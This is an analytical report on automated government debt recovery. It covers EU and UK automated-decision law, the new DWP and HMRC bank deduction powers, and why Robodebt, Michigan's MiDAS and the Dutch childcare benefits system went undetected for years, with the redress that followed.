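In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In that case, a lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court's reasoning could also be used against an agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score. The Dutch benefits model is a harder case, because its score only selected files for checking and an official still had to find a fault.

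The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, rewrote these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Unless sensitive data such as health records are involved, an organisation can generally make them if it tells people, lets them respond and gives them a way to contest the result and get a person to intervene. But this report does not count a person stepping in after a payment has stopped as human review. A process like HMRC's first rollout, in which staff suspended payments without first looking at payroll records, would also have trouble meeting the "meaningful" test.

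The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements. It classes AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's summary of the original proposal said that overseers must be able to "fully understand" the system. The final text requires proper understanding, a more realistic standard for a learned model. The agency using the system must also choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

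The EU AI Act would not have covered most of the systems described here. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to Robodebt's averaging or Australia's demerit points, though it would include the Dutch model. The requirements for high-risk benefit systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

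Article 14 may also be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that overseers have to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate results. To judge discrimination, they may have to apply EU law, whose test depends on context, instead of the statistical measure the supplier chose. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that the software unduly swayed an overseer.

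Review time is easier to measure, but neither Article 22 nor Article 14 sets a minimum per case. An agency with 19 reviewers for 20,000 cases a week would have a weak argument that its review was meaningful, but it might take a court case to establish that.

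## Collecting the money

After an agency decides that someone owes money, the collection method it chooses determines how long it has to correct a mistake before the person loses anything.

If the person still receives a benefit, the agency can pay less each month until it has recovered the debt. An official who spots an error can restore the full rate in time for the next payment. A government can take a tax refund nearly as easily, because the tax office already holds the money, but people often find out only when the refund doesn't arrive.

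An agency can take part of a worker's wages through *garnishment*, in which it orders an employer or bank to hand over the debtor's money. The employer has to comply and has no say in whether the debt is real. The most forceful method is to take money from a bank account, which reaches savings as well as income and works on people who have neither a benefit nor an employer. Private debt collectors can write and phone, but they generally can't take anything without a court order, and the person can refuse to pay.

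The rules differ between countries, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Method | Who hands over the money | Who can stop it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from benefit | The agency | The agency or a tribunal | Before the next payment |
| Tax refund | The tax office | The agency or a tribunal | Often only afterwards, by paying it back |
| Wages | The employer | The agency or a court | Before the next payday |
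| Private collector | The person, under pressure | The person, or the agency by recalling the debt | At any time |
| Bank account | The bank | The agency, a court or a tribunal | Before the bank pays the money over |

### Seizures, penalties and payment plans

When the MiDAS system found fraud, Michigan's unemployment agency could add interest and a penalty of up to 400% of the overpayment before collecting the debt. The penalties went into a state fund, and the fund's growth was an early sign of trouble.

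The agency then took the money from wages and tax refunds. Garnishment in the United States is commonly limited to a quarter of take-home pay. At that rate, a worker taking home US$30,000 a year would need six years and eight months to repay the US$50,000 claim described earlier, even without interest.

If a claimant missed the 30-day deadline to appeal a fraud finding, the finding stood and the agency could collect without having a judge review the evidence first. Claimants had limited time to sue the state, so the Michigan Supreme Court later had to decide when their injury had occurred. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), it ruled that the injury occurred when the agency took their money, rather than when it issued the fraud notice.

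The Australian department that ran Robodebt could take tax refunds without going to court, and Deanna Amato learned of her debt when it took hers. The department also passed unpaid debts to private collection firms. Collectors work from a name and a balance and usually can't see the evidence behind the debt, so they can't check whether someone who disputes the figure is right.

In the Netherlands, much of the damage came from the repayment terms. Parents who had to repay childcare benefit could normally ask for a plan based on what they could afford. The tax office refused such plans to parents it had labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Spread over two years, the €8,000 bill in the earlier example comes to €333 a month, whatever the family earns. The label was based on an official's view of how the debt arose, which has no bearing on how much a family can pay.

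### Britain's direct deduction orders

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, could already recover debts from benefits and wages. To reach someone with neither, it needed a court order, which in England and Wales allowed it to take only a lump sum from a bank account. The government's case for new powers, set out in DWP (2025), is mainly that this is unfair, because former claimants on a salary have to repay while those who are self-employed or living on savings can ignore DWP's letters. In January 2024, 885,000 people who had left benefits owed DWP money and were not repaying it. The official forecaster expected the new powers to recover an extra £565 million.

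Under the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*, DWP can order a bank to deduct a debt from an account, in instalments or all at once, without going to court. The debt powers took effect in June 2026, and ministers sent warning letters to thousands of debtors, according to New Law Journal's *New debt enforcement powers introduced* (2026). But DWP had issued no orders by 21 September because the supporting regulations were not due until October, a minister said in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

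The written procedure is therefore clearer than how it works in practice. It comes from the Code of Practice that DWP (2026) published in June. The Code assigns the assessments and decisions to DWP's enforcement team but does not expressly require a person to make each one, so the last column is partly inference.

| Step | What happens | Does it need a person? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checks | DWP confirms that it can't recover from benefits or wages, and finds bank accounts through credit reference data | Not necessarily |
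| 2. Contact | The team makes at least four attempts, including two letters | If the debtor answers |
| 3. Bank statements | The bank supplies at least three months of statements and must not tell the customer | Not necessarily |
| 4. Affordability | The team assesses income, essential spending and signs of vulnerability | Yes, in practice |
| 5. Notice to the bank | The bank receives the proposed terms and, for a lump sum, blocks the money | No |
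| 6. Notice to the debtor | The debtor has one calendar month to object or explain | If the debtor responds |
| 7. Decision | The team makes, changes or drops the order | Yes, if the debtor has responded |
| 8. Review | The debtor has another month to ask for a review | If the debtor asks |
| 9. Deduction | The bank pays DWP and may charge the debtor its costs | No |
| 10. Appeal | The debtor has a month to appeal to an independent tribunal | Yes |
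| 11. Changes | The debtor can ask DWP to alter the instalments | If the debtor asks |

A debtor who never replies may go through this whole process with only one real human check, the affordability assessment at step 4. That assessment shows whether the person can pay, but not whether they owe anything. By then, the deadline for appealing against the debt has normally passed. In TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 5*, a record of the debate on the bill, a minister said that DWP would already have completed its investigation and established the debt before contacting a bank.

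Many of Robodebt's debts would have met that description, because the department had calculated them and the recipients had not successfully challenged them. The British Code lets debtors raise anything relevant to the proposed order, and DWP's letters must explain what debtors can do if they disagree with a decision. An official shown proof that a debt was false would presumably hesitate to collect it, but the debtor has to get in touch first.

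DWP compares its contact details with the bank's, which may be the best protection against a missed letter. If it finds that it has been writing to an old address, it normally pauses and starts the contact process again. This check might have helped Amato, who had moved house.

The two-month gap between notice and deduction gives people less protection when DWP wants a lump sum. The bank blocks the money as soon as it hears from DWP, and the debtor may receive notice only shortly afterwards. DWP must first be satisfied that the deduction won't cause hardship, but if it has misread their bank statements, the person can't use the money while they dispute the deduction. Regular deductions can also continue during an appeal unless DWP or the tribunal suspends them.

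The bank isn't much of a safeguard either. It can tell DWP that it is unable to carry out an order, but it doesn't judge the debt, and DWP can fine it £500 for failing to comply without a reasonable excuse. The debtor may also have to pay the bank's costs. When DWP asked whether the relevant chapter of its draft Code made these charges clear, the debt charity Money Advice Trust (2026) said it did not. The published Code explains them in more than one place and requires DWP to allow for the maximum charge when working out what the debtor can afford.

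### The objections

The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch opposed the power while the bill was in Parliament, mainly because it would let DWP take money from an account without a judge's approval (*Briefing on the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill*, 2025). Oddly, the Act requires more scrutiny for taking a debtor's driving licence than for taking their savings. DWP can seek to have someone who owes at least £1,000 disqualified from driving, but a court must first find that the person could have paid and had no reasonable excuse for not doing so.

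But court approval would help only if the judge examined the evidence. In the American debt cases described earlier, most lawsuits ended in a ruling against someone who never responded. A British court handling debtors who don't respond in bulk might do little better.

Big Brother Watch also objects that DWP obtains bank statements secretly, and that these can reveal a person's religion, politics or sex life. The Code has since partly answered this objection by requiring DWP's letters to warn debtors that it may obtain statements without further notice. DWP still expects to make up to about 110,000 requests for statements a year, but fewer than 20,000 deduction orders. If both figures were at the top of their ranges, it would make more than five requests for every order. DWP calls the statements a safeguard, and it is hard to see how else it could judge what a debtor who doesn't respond can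 afford.

The group's third complaint is that the power covers people who made innocent mistakes on complicated forms. The government can fairly reply that someone overpaid by mistake may still owe the money. An innocent mistake better justifies collecting the money gently than not collecting it.

Big Brother Watch also points out that HMRC has had a similar power since 2015 with stronger protections, including an in-person visit and a minimum of £5,000 left in the account. The briefing cites a government assessment in which HMRC took money in only 19 of 22,667 cases. Yet HMRC found in 2019 that the power had contributed to collecting £178 million in under three years, according to Financial News' *Government presses on with HMRC bank deductions for tax debts* (2026). The threat of deductions evidently brought in most of that money. As with the ATO's letters to Australian employers, some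 of it may have come from people who didn't owe it.

DWP could afford to check the debts properly. Its ceiling of 20,000 orders a year matches the caseload of Australia's old manual routine. Spending an hour on each of 110,000 sets of statements would take about 68 full-time staff. DWP has promised a "test and learn" period, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *Banks’ and EMIs’ new information and account direct deduction obligations*. It would have to reopen the original overpayment decision in a random sample of cases to learn how many orders fall on people who owe nothing.

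### HMRC's faster version

HMRC now wants a power it can use on far more people, because it considers its existing one too slow and manual for small sums. Each year, debt collection agencies return around 750,000 unpaid debts to HMRC, worth £2 billion. On 28 October 2026, the government decided to continue developing automatic monthly deductions, with draft legislation due in summer 2027.

| | HMRC's 2015 power | DWP's orders | HMRC's plan |
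|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes | A lump sum, leaving at least £5,000 | A lump sum or instalments | Monthly instalments, on debts up to £5,000 for individuals and £10,000 for companies |
| Time between notice and payment | 30 days | About two months | 14 days, as first proposed |
| Who handles the case | Staff, case by case | The enforcement team | Software, unless someone needs extra support |
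| Expected use per year | About 11,000 people and businesses, forecast in 2015 | Under 20,000 orders | Under 250,000 plans |

HMRC's *Proposals to tackle lower value tax debts* (2026) aims for an automated and routine process. If HMRC learned that a debtor was ill, bereaved or otherwise in need of extra support, the automation would pause and a trained officer would review the case. HMRC acknowledges that it may not know about such needs if the person has never been in touch. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British tax charity, warns in its own *Proposals to tackle lower value tax debts* (2026) that people who seem not to engage haven't always chosen to ignore HMRC.

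HMRC cites similar powers in four other countries, including the Netherlands and Australia, as evidence that automatic bank deductions work. The Dutch version, which recovers debts of up to €1,500, can draw on a debtor's authorised overdraft, so the person then owes the bank instead. These examples show that the method is practical, but give little evidence of how many of the debts were correct.

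The plan has strengths. HMRC would use it only after about ten attempts at contact over nine to 12 months, and would assess affordability first. If someone claimed that HMRC had taken a payment in error, it would refund the money while it investigated. Instalments also limit the damage from a mistake. Individuals who owe less than £5,000 owe about £950 on average, so a debtor on a 12-month plan who noticed the first deduction would have lost about £79 rather than the full amount.

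The greatest risk probably comes from the debts that HMRC enters into the system. According to Financial News, the plan covers child benefit debts as well as tax. HMRC's child benefit checks treated thousands of people who didn't reply as having emigrated. If HMRC billed one of them for past payments and they missed that letter too, the debt could become final and qualify for automatic collection because they had never answered.

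A person could catch some of these cases by checking how the debt arose. Checking 250,000 cases a year at half an hour each would take about 78 officers. HMRC could start with debts based on someone's failure to respond, which would take fewer officers.

### What waiting can and can't catch

Each waiting period gives someone a chance to notice an error while the agency can still fix it without a refund. Payment systems that settle instantly would remove these periods, but what happens during a wait matters more than how long it lasts.

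Suppose an agency is pursuing 1,000 false debts and its letters reach 800 of the people. After each letter, half of the recipients who haven't yet objected do so. After two letters, 400 false debts remain unchallenged, half of them among people who have received nothing. After ten letters, about 201 remain, almost all belonging to people whose letters go to the wrong address, so an eleventh letter would have almost no effect.

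Waiting two months to collect a £950 debt costs the agency about £6 at an interest rate of 4% a year. The more serious risk is that some debtors will use the time to move their money, which is why DWP blocks lump sums before it tells them. It could reserve that step for people whose statements suggest they are hiding money, and give everyone else notice first.

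## Noticing that the system is failing

A waiting period can protect someone from a mistake, but it won't reveal that the method behind the mistake is wrong. To stop a faulty system, somebody has to notice the same error in many cases, report it to a person who can stop the system, and persuade that person to act. A system's *detection lag* is the time between its first wrong decisions and the day it stops. In several of these cases, the agency had good evidence that its system was failing long before it stopped using it.

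### The cost of each week

The number of people an agency wrongly pursues is roughly:

people wrongly pursued = cases per week × wrong share × weeks until the system stops

If a system handles 20,000 cases a week and gets 40% of them wrong, it wrongly pursues 160,000 people in 20 weeks, or 8,000 if it stops after one week. At Australia's old manual pace of 20,000 files a year, the same error rate would affect about 3,100 people in 20 weeks.

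Before launch, an agency may not know what share of its decisions will be wrong, but it can choose how many cases to open each week. Suppose it needs 20 weeks to learn whether its decisions were right, fears that 40% will be wrong, and will accept at most 500 mistakes. It can then open about 62 cases a week. When HMRC restarted its child benefit checks, its initial limit was close to that, at 50 cases a week.

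The table shows how long four practices continued after a documented warning, which was not always the first.

| System | Warning | When the practice stopped | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, December 2014 | November 2019 | 59 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Internal memo, March 2017 | October 2019 | 31 |
| MiDAS | Judge's ruling, July 2014 | August 2015 | 13 |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 |

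### Advice that averaging needed a new law

In June 2014, compliance staff at Australia's Department of Human Services proposed using averaged tax data to decide what people had been entitled to, and wrote that the law did not prevent this. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they had completely misunderstood a provision that allows averaging only in specific circumstances.

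The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, objected, and its lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services also had clear evidence of a problem with averaging before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, and the figure doesn't mean that 95% of the people owed nothing.

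Social Services put its objections in writing in January 2015. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, sent them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then reworded the proposal to remove any mention of averaging or the need for new legislation. The minister still learned from the version he signed in February that the law would have to change. The version that reached Cabinet's spending committee in March included an assurance that how the department assessed income would not change.

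The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the departments prepared that proposal. It cleared four of the six people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, and Kathryn Campbell, then head of Human Services. It did not refer Withnell for prosecution because key admissions made to the investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

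The pressure to keep Robodebt running came from the budget. Officials knew that Morrison had publicly promised savings from welfare. Between 2014–15 and 2021–22 the government budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings from Robodebt and got an estimated A$406 million. Once a government has counted savings in its budget, anyone who reports a fault is also reporting a budget shortfall. Holmes concluded that the focus on savings meant that stopping "was never an option".

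### A success rate that proved nothing

Human Services tried the method on 2,600 people in May and June 2015. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Because the department calculated debts by averaging when people did not respond, averaging would be routine rather than a last resort. Staff drafted a briefing for Campbell on the pilot, but it went no further.

Colleen Taylor, one of the compliance officers who had raised concerns in early 2016, wrote directly to Campbell on 25 January 2017. That day, Campbell assured staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Holmes found that the assurance was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

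Public debate focused on the share of letters that led to debts. About 80% of the people who received a first letter between July and December 2016 ended up with a debt. Critics called this a 20% error rate, which the department denied. Both sides counted a debt as correct simply because the department had raised it. If a system bills people who don't reply, a high proportion of letters will lead to debts whether or not the recipients owe money.

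In early 2017, the department also hired the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme. PwC nearly finished a report describing the scheme's flaws, but the department never took delivery of it.

### Rulings that nobody published

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal held first reviews in private and did not publish the decisions, but it usually published the result if either side asked for a second review. The department could therefore keep a defeat unpublished by not seeking a second review.

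Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counted these tribunal decisions from 2016 to 2022. The tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 of them and accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case in about 114. Kyrou, a judge who was then the tribunal's president, said the department never challenged an adverse ruling by seeking a second review. In May 2018 a government lawyer recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

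Carney, a tribunal member, made one of the most important rulings on 8 March 2017, when he found that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and directed the department to use the person's fortnightly salary records instead. The department's lawyers found no error in his reasoning. The department kept averaging everyone else's income, on the grounds that not every tribunal member agreed with him, and did not tell other members about his decision.

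Only about one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, according to Carney. Kyrou's two counts add up to 545 decisions, which would be closer to one in 1,500. On either figure, almost everyone paid, gave up or settled the matter some other way. People first had to go through an internal review, and many didn't know which part of the decision a computer had made.

Yet at 20,000 debts a week, one in 2,000 is ten cases a week. Reviewing ten cases can't protect the other 19,990 people, but it is enough to expose a legal flaw that affects every averaged debt. The department's appeals branch had compiled a summary of such cases by April 2017. It sent the summary to the chief lawyer, who accepted at the royal commission that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring legal issues in tribunal decisions.

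### An inquiry that relied on the department's word

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017 and asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. By then, Social Services had obtained the new advice defending averaging as a last resort. It sent the Ombudsman that advice but not the 2014 warning.

Human Services, meanwhile, had given the Ombudsman the proposal that Morrison signed in 2015, which mentioned a change in the law. The Ombudsman's office asked again, and on 1 March Social Services supplied both pieces of advice with an explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) contains its finding that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, knew three statements in that explanation were misleading:

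- Human Services had adjusted how it planned to use averaging after Social Services raised concerns.
- Social Services had therefore dropped its view that the law needed to change.
- The 2014 advice was about a different proposal.

The Ombudsman's report, published in April 2017, included a letter in which the head of Social Services said that the scheme complied with the law. The Ombudsman gave that assurance substantial weight. Both departments then cited the report in defence of the scheme, so Social Services' own claim appeared to have an independent watchdog's support. When a new minister took over in December 2017, officials told him that the scheme's legal basis was sound.

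The Ombudsman nearly raised the issue again in 2019, in a draft follow-up report with a section on legality. Renée Leon, who by then ran Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section. Later that month, government lawyers advised her department that a woman suing over her debt had a good chance of winning. Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman, although Holmes did not find that she acted in bad faith in the events that followed.

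Even the Solicitor-General's opinion took time to have an effect. It arrived on 24 September 2019, the minister learned of it on 29 October, and the government announced the end of debts based solely on averaging on 19 November. Robodebt raised an average of about 3,500 debts a week over its life. At that rate, it would have raised about 28,000 debts in the eight weeks between the opinion and the announcement, though the actual rate in those weeks may have been quite different.

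### Michigan's penalties and a Dutch memo

The warning sign in Michigan was the growth of the unemployment agency's penalty and interest fund from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to state House budget analysts' figures reported by the Small Business Association of Michigan. The growth looked like success because the state had wanted the new system to find more fraud and raise more revenue.

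Some growth was to be expected, since the agency had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years before it automated. But the fund was now 33 times as large, and its balance couldn't show whether the agency was catching more fraud or making more false accusations, because penalties from both went into it. Lawmakers also had a reason not to ask, because the state could spend the money. One later state budget drew $68 million from the unemployment agency's money and still left a balance of more than $100 million.

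The agency could have checked the accuracy of its fraud findings with little effort by reopening 100 of them at random. If 93% had been wrong, as in the batch it later reviewed, even a sample of ten would have been alarming.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had wrongly stopped the childcare benefit of parents caught up in a fraud investigation and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside. They could still cite the country's highest administrative court, which had not yet abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. The public learned of the memo only in 2020.

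### Was automation to blame?

A defender of automation could object that the software is nearly irrelevant to this history because it did what people had told it to do. Officials proposed averaging and withheld the legal advice, ministers defended the scheme, and lawyers chose not to appeal.

Robodebt started in July 2015 as a manual programme, a year before the online system went live, and its staff already used averaging far more than the department had before. In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, responded to the outcry by adding a manual step before the department could calculate a debt by averaging. The step made little difference legally or in practice. Over the next three financial years, between 52% and 66% of debts each year still involved averaging. The staff who carried out the step were applying an unlawful rule and had no authority to reject it.

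The strongest evidence for the objection is Australia's income apportionment mistake, which lasted from 2004 to 2020. Employers' pay fortnights often overlap two of the fortnights Centrelink uses to calculate benefits. The law required Centrelink to count earnings in the benefit fortnight in which the person first earned, derived or received them. Payslips often didn't show which days the money was for, and the department chose not to ask employers routinely, so Centrelink made assumptions about when people had earned the money.

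Suppose a casual worker earns A$700 in a pay fortnight, all of it in the second week, and a new benefit fortnight starts that week. If Centrelink spreads the pay evenly, it counts A$350 in each benefit fortnight. Under the simplified income test used earlier, the worker loses A$100 of benefit in each, or A$200 altogether. The correct reduction is A$275, all in the second fortnight, so Centrelink has paid A$75 too much. Spreading the pay can also underpay someone who earned too much in the second fortnight to get any benefit, by wrongly reducing their benefit in the first.

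This was Robodebt's mistake on a much smaller scale, over two weeks rather than a year. According to Carney, it was unintentional, and nobody detected it at the time. It involved no savings target or hidden legal advice. Staff handled payslips throughout those 16 years and still missed it. The tribunal ruled the practice unlawful in 2024, and the Federal Court agreed on different grounds, although a High Court appeal was still pending when Carney wrote.

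Having people in the process doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a misreading of the law, particularly when the sums are small and nobody is accused of anything. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, made the fault public within months of the full launch.

The objection is much weaker on the amount of harm. If the department had kept to 20,000 files a year throughout Robodebt's 52 months, it would have raised only about 87,000 bad debts even if every file had led to one. It raised 794,000, so nearly nine in ten depended on the higher volume. When the online process failed, the department brought in many temporary staff, but mainly to handle enquiries from the public.

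The objection also leaves out what the department's remaining staff could see. Taylor had noticed that Robodebt couldn't gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. Under the old process she could have asked the employer and dropped a false debt, but now she could only complain to her managers.

Two of the other systems failed without politics like Robodebt's. No minister wanted the Targeted Compliance Framework to cancel payments unlawfully, but Parliament changed the law and nobody updated the software. HMRC had a lawful aim and useful data, but 61% of the closed cases in its first rollout turned out to involve eligible people.

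People were responsible for Robodebt's unlawful method, and a cautious department using the same software would not have done the same damage. But automation let a bad decision reach half a million people by removing the officers who could have stopped it in individual cases. Removing them was a policy choice, made largely to save money.

The two explanations call for different remedies. For the failures of law and politics, Holmes recommended that every new spending proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go to Cabinet with the proposal. This would have exposed the 2014 advice, but it would not have helped HMRC's claimants, who needed a slower launch and a check before their payments stopped.

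### What outsiders can see

If an agency won't act on its own evidence, someone else needs access to it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations on this:

- **17.1** asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms.
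- **17.2** asked it to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, in full or in principle. That count excludes the commission's separate call to repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects Cabinet documents such as the misleading 2015 proposal.

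Progress on the two automation recommendations has been slow. The government consulted on a legal framework in November 2024, but its paper didn't address the oversight body, according to Carney. In December 2025 a national AI plan dropped the idea of standalone AI legislation. Carney thought a planned AI safety institute might at best take on some of the monitoring. Services Australia has published a statement on its use of automation since February 2025, and promises to pause any system immediately if it stops meeting the agency's own requirements. A government-wide AI policy uses mandatory language, but Carney calls its monitoring and enforcement "murky, to say the least".

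The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and freedom of information, tested how much a member of the public could find out about automated decision making at 23 agencies legally allowed to use it. Staff searched each agency's website in October 2025, and OAIC published the results in January 2026 as *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

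| What the agency's published information contained | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that it automates decisions | 4 |
| A mention of automated decisions, without confirming their use | 9 |
| No mention | 10 |

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy on when or how it automates decisions, and the four that confirmed using automation were unclear about the details. The review doesn't show that the other 19 were hiding automation, because the OAIC didn't ask the agencies whether they used it, and an agency with permission to automate may not do so. But outside evidence suggested that two of the 19 probably did.

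The OAIC also pointed to an existing protection in the Freedom of Information Act. An agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. A Robodebt recipient could arguably have relied on this, because many people would have kept their old payslips if the department had announced years earlier that it would average their income unless they produced them.

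Since the review, the OAIC has updated its guidelines to implement the recommendations, according to its *ICON alert edition 30*. A separate duty to include information about automated decisions in privacy policies begins on 10 December 2026, according to its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026).

The tribunal system has changed more. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal, must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou argued that with these powers the tribunal would have taken steps to address Robodebt by March 2017, but acknowledged that the department could have avoided a ruling by settling. Carney welcomes the changes but points out that the tribunal still learns of a problem only if enough people appeal. Public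 servants now also have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

Publishing the rules would have helped less than one might expect. The public knew about income averaging by the end of 2016. In July 2017 Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, criticised the scheme's legal basis at an administrative law conference, and one of the department's lawyers sent colleagues a summary as he spoke. The scheme continued for another 28 months.

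An auditor with access to individual files could do more, especially if it checked a random sample against payslips and published the share of decisions that were wrong. But recommendation 17.2 mentions only monitoring and auditing, not the power to stop a system. Even an auditor with that power would need time to work. If it reported monthly on a system that handled 20,000 cases a week and decided 40% of them wrongly, about 35,000 people would have received wrong decisions before its first report.

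## Stopping, repaying and compensating

After an agency stops a faulty system, the people it wronged still need *redress*, meaning refunds, compensation and corrected records. HMRC could begin redress within months because it had suspended child benefit and only had to restart the payments. Most people in the other cases waited years.

| Case | First harm | First general refund or payment | Further compensation |
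|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | Refunds, by 2017 | Early 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | From 2004 | Flat €30,000, from 2021 | Still under way |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Refunds, from July 2020 | 2021 settlement, and another due by the end of 2026 |
| Unlawful cancellations, Australia | April 2022 | Back-pay, second half of 2025 | By separate claim |

### Michigan's six-month window

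In *Bauserman*, three men sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in 2015 over false fraud accusations by its MiDAS software. The state repaid the money it had taken but fought for seven years against paying damages, according to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused*. One of the accused, David Vela, said the agency had written to the wrong address. The agency claimed more than US$25,000 from him and garnished his wages, and he worked overtime to get by.

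In summer 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages. Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, had appealed to that court, although she had called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" when she ran for office in 2018. In October 2022 she agreed to settle for US$20 million. In January 2024, more than ten years after the first accusations, a judge approved the deal, Bridge Michigan reported, with cheques due within a few months.

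About 3,200 people shared the money, or 8% of the roughly 40,000 whom MiDAS had wrongly accused. The settlement left out anyone the agency had accused but never collected from, and anyone who first lost money before 9 March 2015, when MiDAS had already been running for 17 months. That cutoff was six months before the plaintiffs sued, because Michigan law generally gives people six months from an injury to notify the state of a claim. Even fewer people would have qualified if the state supreme court had counted the six months from the fraud notice instead of the seizure.

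Such a deadline lets a state investigate claims while the evidence is fresh. But the agency already had records of the money it had taken, and many of the accused could not have worked out within six months what had gone wrong. People whose wages the agency first garnished in February 2015 got only a refund, while those first garnished in April also got an average of US$6,250 each, before lawyers' fees. Michael Pitt, a lawyer for the claimants, said everyone in the group would receive more than their losses.

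The US$20 million settlement was far less than the US$78 million the state had budgeted to replace MiDAS. An even split among everyone wrongly accused would have given each person about US$500.

### What Robodebt cost

Australia began refunding Robodebt's unlawful debts in July 2020, eight months after it stopped raising debts by averaging income alone. People didn't have to apply, because one rule had produced all of these debts and the department could identify them. The department had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to the 2021 judgment that approved the first class action settlement. That settlement added A$112 million, an average of roughly A$260 across the 433,000 people with an invalid debt.

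The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026 (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will receive an average of A$3,800, almost 15 times the average from 2021. They would probably have received nothing more without an inquiry that could demand documents.

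The money was due before the end of 2026. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the class action's funder appealed over its own payout in August.

Many claimants are still on benefits, which a payout could have reduced. Under the simplified income test used earlier, someone whose earnings already reduced their benefit could have lost up to half of the A$3,800. In September 2026 the government proposed exempting the payouts from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The bill covering the income tests received royal assent eight days after it was introduced, according to the dates in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

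The usual figure for Robodebt's total cost is A$2.4 billion. It combines A$1,751 million in debts that the government refunded or wrote off, A$112 million from the first settlement and A$548.5 million from the second, including costs. The refunds and write-offs alone slightly exceed the A$1.7 billion the government had expected the whole package to save.

Only part of this total was a loss to taxpayers. About A$1 billion was debt the government had claimed but never collected, and the refunds returned money to the people it came from. A fairer comparison is between the two settlements, totalling about A$660 million, and the scheme's estimated savings of A$406 million. On that basis the scheme still lost about A$250 million, before counting the cost of running it and winding it up.

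### The Dutch flat payment

In December 2020 the Dutch government decided to pay €30,000 to every affected parent after only a brief check. According to the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration's *Compensation scheme*, a case officer then works out exactly what each parent should receive. A parent entitled to €45,000 gets another €15,000, and one entitled to less than €30,000 still keeps the full €30,000.

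The government had expected a few thousand victims. More than 68,000 people came forward, and 44,000 received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

The flat payment got money to families early but did not close their cases. Parents had filed about 12,000 objections by early September 2024, and officials had settled 3,600 of them, according to Leiden University's *Outcry over unorthodox measures*. The government offered parents €5,000 to drop their objections, partly because it had to pay penalties for the delay. Ymre Schuurmans, a professor of administrative law, said the offer would not satisfy parents who wanted to know why the tax office had labelled them frauds.

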